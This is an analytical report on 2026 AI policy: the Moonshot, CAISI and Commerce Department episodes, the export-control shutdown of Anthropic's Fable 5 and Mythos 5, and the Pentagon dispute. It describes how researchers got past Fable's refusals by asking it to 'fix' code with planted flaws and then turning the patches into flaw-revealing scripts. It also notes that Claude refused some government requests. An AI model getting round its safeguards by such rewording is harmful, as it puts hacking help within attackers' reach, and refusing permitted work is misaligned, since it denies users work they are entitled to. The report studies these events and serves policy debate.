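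Testing without permission may have influenced Moonshot. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability.

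AISI and CAISI may have prompted the change, since they had criticised K3's safeguards three months earlier, but Moonshot did not attribute it to them. It may instead have been responding to export controls on AI technology for generating malware, which China had proposed a week before the announcement. The change also differs from what the institutes had tested. They had found that K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, whereas Moonshot tried to make its successor, K3.1 Pro, less able to help. This approach makes more sense for an open-weight model, because users can remove refusals more easily than they can teach the model a missing skill. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3.

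### Closed models and the risk of a ban

When a developer keeps its weights private, an uninvited tester has to use the public product. The company can see every question, change the model without notice and close the tester's account. Its terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what a safeguard test involves. A biologist checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a virus more infectious sends the same messages as someone who wants the instructions.

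Losing an account can end a study before the researcher has repeated the key results, and may cut off access to a tool the researcher needs for other work. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce frames from well-known films, reported that the company had banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account. A company would probably hesitate to do this to AISI, because the ban would become news. A doctoral student has less protection and may choose a safer subject without anyone knowing.

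Testing without permission also carries legal risk. Companies can sue researchers for breach of contract, and researchers may fear liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Few may ever face a lawsuit, but a university's lawyers can still advise against a project whose legal position is unclear.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. Both are necessary because a researcher who is safe from lawsuits still cannot test the company's model without an account.

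Companies reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet applicants, so that a developer could not admit only researchers friendly to it. They also suggested a transparent appeals process for people who lose access. Researchers would still be liable under such a safe harbour for stealing users' data or using a discovered flaw to cause harm.

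American researchers have gained only partial protection. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account, and it may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice, which may not involve a security flaw. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which a copyright exemption would not change.

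The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. They also promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings. Among other conditions, evaluators must not disrupt the service and must follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher it turns down may have only an ordinary account under the ordinary terms of service.

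## American voluntary testing and the order against Anthropic's models

CAISI can test open-weight models without permission, but it must ask developers for access to unreleased closed models. From 2024 it did so through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, used a much stronger power and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models. The models became unavailable to all users within hours.

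### What CAISI's agreements allow

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

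On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies could take part. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had also updated their memoranda (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*), so five of the leading American developers had now agreed to testing.

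None of this lets CAISI make a company submit a particular model, postpone a launch or fix a weakness. The public also learns little from the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

CAISI also cannot promise a company that a good test result will stop the rest of the government from intervening. This hardly mattered while it showed no interest in blocking models.

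### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House began work on an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for agencies to measure one kind of danger, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its testing scheme does not cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

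The order tells agencies to build a classified set of hacking tests and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work. They have to consult NIST, but the order gives no role of its own to CAISI, which had done more of this testing in public view than any other American agency.

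Under the voluntary framework that these agencies were to design, a developer could ask whether its model was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that the president had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders said it would slow American companies down relative to China.

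Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The clause does not remove powers that agencies already hold, and a later clause expressly preserves them. The Commerce Department already had the power to require licences for exports.

The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a big developer declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the details, and neither a threshold nor a framework was in place when Anthropic launched its next models on 9 June.

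### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection.

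On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called senior officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning.

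Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. The blogger thezvi quoted her description in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Through several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Such a repair could help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

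Officials spent hours on the phone with Anthropic early on Friday, trying to get it to withdraw the model, but Anthropic declined. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and its account appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

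The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and many of its own staff were foreign. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have intended this. The Wall Street Journal reported that he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not stay available.

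Bargaining theory would have predicted that Anthropic would give way before the letter came. It had filed confidentially to sell shares a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and had a strong reason to avoid a public clash with the government. Its refusal makes more sense if it didn't expect the sanction, since no government had ever used export controls to stop people from using an AI model. Amodei spoke to officials after they told the company that export rules were coming, but it is unclear from published accounts whether this was before or after the 90 minutes ran out. If Anthropic first heard the threat clearly when it was too late to comply, the threat gave it no reason to do so.

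### Where the accounts differ

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the administration's version the next day, and Tom's Hardware summarised it in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Other officials spoke to Politico anonymously, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

| Disputed point | Administration | Anthropic |
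|---|---|---|
| What Amazon had found | A way past the guardrails to Mythos's hacking abilities | A narrow bypass that gave only routine help, available from other public models |
| The request on Friday | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model; officials begged for hours | Ninety minutes to withdraw both models, with no details of the threat |
| Anthropic's answer | It refused, and put its product ahead of safety | It explained why the finding was minor |
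| Chinese access to Mythos | Part of the motive, according to one person familiar with the matter | Officials did not raise it when they discussed the jailbreak |
| Reason for the order | A last resort, unrelated to earlier disputes | Probably a misunderstanding, and out of proportion |

The two accounts of Friday can both be true, since officials may have pleaded with Anthropic all morning and then set a deadline. Refusing to fix the flaw is also not much different from refusing to withdraw the model, because Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in an afternoon.

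The published evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and also chose the outside reader, Moussouris. But nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

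The administration's argument was stronger than that comparison suggests. If a simple request gets a model past its guardrails, a harmless result is not very reassuring, because the next person may ask for something worse. thezvi, who thought there had been no real jailbreak, proposed an experiment that would settle the matter, and it is the kind of test CAISI exists to run. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a hole that Mythos can find and exploit but weaker models cannot. They would then see whether someone who doesn't know where the hole is can exploit it with Fable by using Amazon's method.

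It is unclear whether CAISI ran any such evaluation before the letter went out. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, but if its account is accurate, the department's own evaluators thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

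### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. At first the company could not be sure what would satisfy the government. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that another official had told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak, but it had no control over how quickly federal agencies patched their computers.

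On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one.

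Anthropic itself judged that the classifier added little safety, since it blocks help that anyone can get elsewhere. The government gained more from Anthropic's promises about access. The company promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to assign engineers to work with the government's testers and to supply computing power for their research. Some of this work was already under way, but CAISI's agreements had never let it demand any of it. In that sense the order worked, and an evaluation body will probably benefit from it.

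Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. This resembles the renewed threat that Segerson and Wu recommend for polluting farmers. But he could also reimpose them if circumstances changed, which Anthropic can't control. That possibility keeps r, the chance of punishment after complying, above zero in the formula from the section on bargaining theory.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

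The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually changes those rules in public, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China. No earlier letter is known to have been as broad as the one sent to Anthropic.

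BIS uses these letters to act quickly. It does not have to invite comments first, and Kessler told the committee that, unlike when it reviews a licence application, it does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off.

The rule Lutnick cited concerns exports that would serve the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. He also relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether he had met this provision's requirements for consultation and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration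 Regulations* (2026)).

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. The rule does not treat citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals. It fits the case of an Anthropic engineer on a work visa who handles the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the cleanest fit for export controls. He adds that a control limited to them might have barred some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and would not have affected its customers.

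Customers never receive the weights. They type a question, a computer in a data centre runs the model, and they get an answer. To reach them, the Commerce Department has to treat that exchange as a release of the technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay lists several reasons to doubt this:

- In 2016 BIS explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works.
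- BIS has treated cloud computing, in which customers use distant machines, as a service outside these regulations.
- The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that computers run. People can sometimes reconstruct the first from the second with a lot of work, and the rule still exempts it.

Rozenshtein also points to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, and its supporters probably would not have needed it if the law already covered such use.

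The department has two decent replies. First, enough access to a model can transfer much of what makes the technology valuable, because a foreign company can send the model millions of questions and train its own on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do it. Second, the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools, so an answer that explains how to build such a tool might count as technology. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including answers unrelated to any controlled item, such as those about cooking or tax returns.

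Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay found it novel and uncertain. Both accept that the legal case is strongest for model weights. It weakens as the order extends to ordinary use, the activity the government most wanted to stop.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic had more to gain from the same arguments but chose to negotiate. thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but thought a lawsuit would mostly end the chance of a political settlement. A lawsuit also takes time, and Anthropic was losing business every day. A legally doubtful order can be nearly as effective as a lawful one against a company in that position.

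### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 and had been showing it to officials for a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June and with Lutnick on 24 June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser then asked the company to limit the release so that the government could test the model's security first, according to Quartz (2026).

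On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the restrictions would be this tight, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared the model for wide release.

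OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Fortune (2026)). The cooperation was legally voluntary, since OpenAI received no order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic lost its models, so the export controls did not start the cooperation.

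They probably did change what OpenAI thought would happen if it refused. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had turned down a similar request and lost its best products by that evening, so the government did not have to threaten OpenAI. A person familiar with the order had told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House, and OpenAI's response fits that prediction.

OpenAI received a milder restriction because it complied. Its launch was limited for 12 days, while Anthropic could not sell either model for two weeks and had no public version for nearly three weeks. That difference gives developers a reason to comply when officials make a request, but less reason to cooperate before then. Anthropic had signed one of the first two testing agreements, let the government attack its safeguards and announced its launch date in advance, but none of this prevented the order against its models.

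### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question had mattered in practice since September, when the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

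Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an enemy could learn what the NSA worries about. These risks do not justify secrecy about who decides, how long a review may last and what a developer can do if it disagrees. A start-up that is not yet in touch with the White House cannot find out whether it is expected to take part.

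### Licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government now acts as a licensing authority. It sets the standard a model has to meet, decides who gets early access and tells the company when it can sell the model. The paper argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. Transformer and the R Street Institute, which have quite different politics, reached much the same conclusion within days of the June order.

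The best evidence that the scheme is not very voluntary comes from Kessler, who can block a company's product. In July, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the route in the executive order.

However, no statute or published rule requires developers to get permission, and a developer could still release a model without asking. One official said in June that the government did not regard other models as threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. That defence has since weakened, because GPT-5.6 went through a review two weeks later and newer models have surpassed Mythos 5.

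This arrangement may be worse than licensing. People who apply for a licence to fly a plane or sell a drug can read the requirements and expect approval if they meet them. Developers now bear the main burden of licensing, the wait for permission, without that assurance. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom thezvi quotes, compared approval without standards to a beauty contest, in which companies compete to please the official in charge.

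### The case for acting fast

If a government thinks the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have failed, it cannot spend six months writing a regulation. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and an attacker needs only hours. Switching a model off by mistake loses money and goodwill, but leaving a dangerous one on might let attackers disable the computers of a hospital or a power grid. Several of the order's critics accept this part of the case for it. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that another administration might have done the same, and thezvi thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued its case. Amodei had written days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed that its risks were unacceptable.

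Urgency is a good justification for how the government acted on the first night, but a much weaker one for the following two weeks, when it could have put its evidence in writing. Urgency also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which only selected partners had and were using to repair software. Officials may have had a separate concern about that model, because Semafor reported worries that one partner, apparently a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China. If so, Lutnick could have removed that partner from the list without cutting off the others.

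Anthropic's history with the administration makes the motive for the order harder to judge. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection. The quick settlement supports his denial, since officials who wanted to crush the company would have had little reason to settle in under three weeks. But because the order gave no reasons, other developers have to guess at the motive. If they think Anthropic was punished for its politics, they will conclude that they can protect themselves by staying on good terms with the White House rather than by building better safeguards.

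### The cost of unclear rules

After the order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, and the research firm Gartner told its clients that they could now lose a product through government intervention as well as supplier failure (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The order also threatened to shut out AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

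Some of these customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off and whose safeguards users can remove. That would undermine an order meant to keep hacking tools out of the wrong hands. But customers can move only so far from American models, because no other country has comparable data centres or chips, as Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios. By autumn, European and British institutions were still trying to get American models rather than do without them.

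Uncertainty could also discourage people from looking for flaws. Amazon's researchers did what outside testers should do, and as a result the product came off the market. A developer that fears the same may give outsiders less access or ask them to keep quiet, while a rival has a new reason to report whatever it can find. Anthropic responded in a healthier way by offering to review jailbreaks from independent researchers, but it did so after the government had lifted the controls.

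A common scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks would reduce both problems. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability it gives the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the last, because people often ask AI models to fix code. The overall score would therefore depend heavily on how each point is weighted, and companies that sell models should not be the only ones to set the weights. CAISI could reasonably set them, and it could score a reported jailbreak within a day or two if developers had already given it access.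 The score would help officials justify an urgent order and make it harder for them to issue a needless one.

### Bills to put the power in law

Congress could replace private letters with a statute in several ways. The Center for American Progress sees early attempts in the FRONTIER Act and the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a way to shut down dangerous models. The center wants any such power to be temporary. The government would have to disclose each use, which courts could review and Congress could overturn.

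Other proposals deal with testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets out security testing and transparency for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House bill of 10 November would go furthest, by making most deployments depend on the NSA's recommendations. The Remote Access Security Act would instead strengthen the Commerce Department's claim to authority over users abroad. Rozenshtein describes it as settling where export law applies, but not what makes a model too dangerous to release.

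In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, House members raised most of the questions a good law would have to settle. They asked what evidence he had, who had evaluated it, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get its models back. A statute that settled those questions in advance would make the threat more believable, because officials would no longer depend on a strained reading of export law. It would also give developers a promise that a court can enforce, which neither CAISI nor Lutnick has been able to offer.

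Kessler told the committee that he expected the government to write more rules for frontier models, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

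## Government purchasing: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The export-control order of June 2026 was the US government's second severe sanction against Anthropic that year. The first, in February, arose from a contract. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved to bar Anthropic from military work because the company would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

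### How a buyer gains leverage

A government can start by insisting on a contract clause. A seller that objects can turn down the contract and lose one customer. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Eligibility rules apply earlier, because a company must meet them before it can compete for the work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects, and that Claude also needed authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security certification for cloud services. Developers tolerate these requirements because one approval lets them compete for many contracts.

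An agency can also exclude a supplier. The harm to the supplier depends on whether the ban extends to contractors, who do much of the military's work and use other firms' software to do it. A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids contractors to provide or use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the work only indirectly. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the risk of a violation, so the supplier can lose more business than the clause forbids.

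### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

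In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit on Claude's use before the model could go onto a new platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. From December until early March he exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

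The Pentagon objected to a software company having a say in lawful military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which a commander mid-operation could hardly do. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what its tools will do.

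Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

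### Why reports give both February and March

News reports date the designation differently because the government announced it before completing the legal steps.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump told all federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and barred military contractors from any business with it |
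| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal determinations |
| 4 March | Anthropic received notice |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and formally made it on 3 March. Anthropic said in its 2026 brief to the appeals court in Washington that it did not see one of the determinations until 19 March.

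OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. That gave the Pentagon a good fallback. Amodei told his staff that the protections OpenAI claimed to have won were "safety theater", though as a rival he may be biased.

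The talks with Anthropic nevertheless continued for a few days. On 2 March Michael signed a memorandum describing the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". But neither side gave way on the two remaining limits, and they did not reach a deal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate laws, and a challenge to each goes to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

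| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
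| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the California case, the government's reasons were those in Michael's four-page memorandum, where he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access Claude once it is on the military's systems, and that it can change Claude only by supplying a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government did not contest this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The court found no evidence that the company would do so, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

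The judge, Rita Lin, also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done so instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The Pentagon should also have told Congress which milder measures it had considered, but its letters to congressional committees left this out. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Read literally, the ban would have stopped any company that sold to the armed forces from renting computers to Anthropic.

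The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the word does not require a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that Claude had sometimes refused requests from government users, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more refusals. The government's most-cited example was weak, because the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court also accepted that Hegseth could drop Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

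Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike, even lawful terms applied in good faith. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

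The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit judges had "no quarrel" with the finding that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit reasonably pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Amodei's public advocacy and acted only when he refused the clause. But Hegseth dwelt on the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael's memorandum included its statements to the press as part of the risk. Amodei's refusal could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic.

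Anthropic's victory in California has limited practical value. Either designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work, so the government had to win only once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The surviving ban covers the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it, not the whole federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had overturned panels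 that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California the court issued a permanent injunction, and *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review) reported in October that nothing further had happened there.

### The sums at stake

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. If "several billion" means at least $2 billion, the agreement was worth at most a twentieth of the expected loss and less than a twentieth of the company's revenue. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers.

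More than 100 business customers immediately contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

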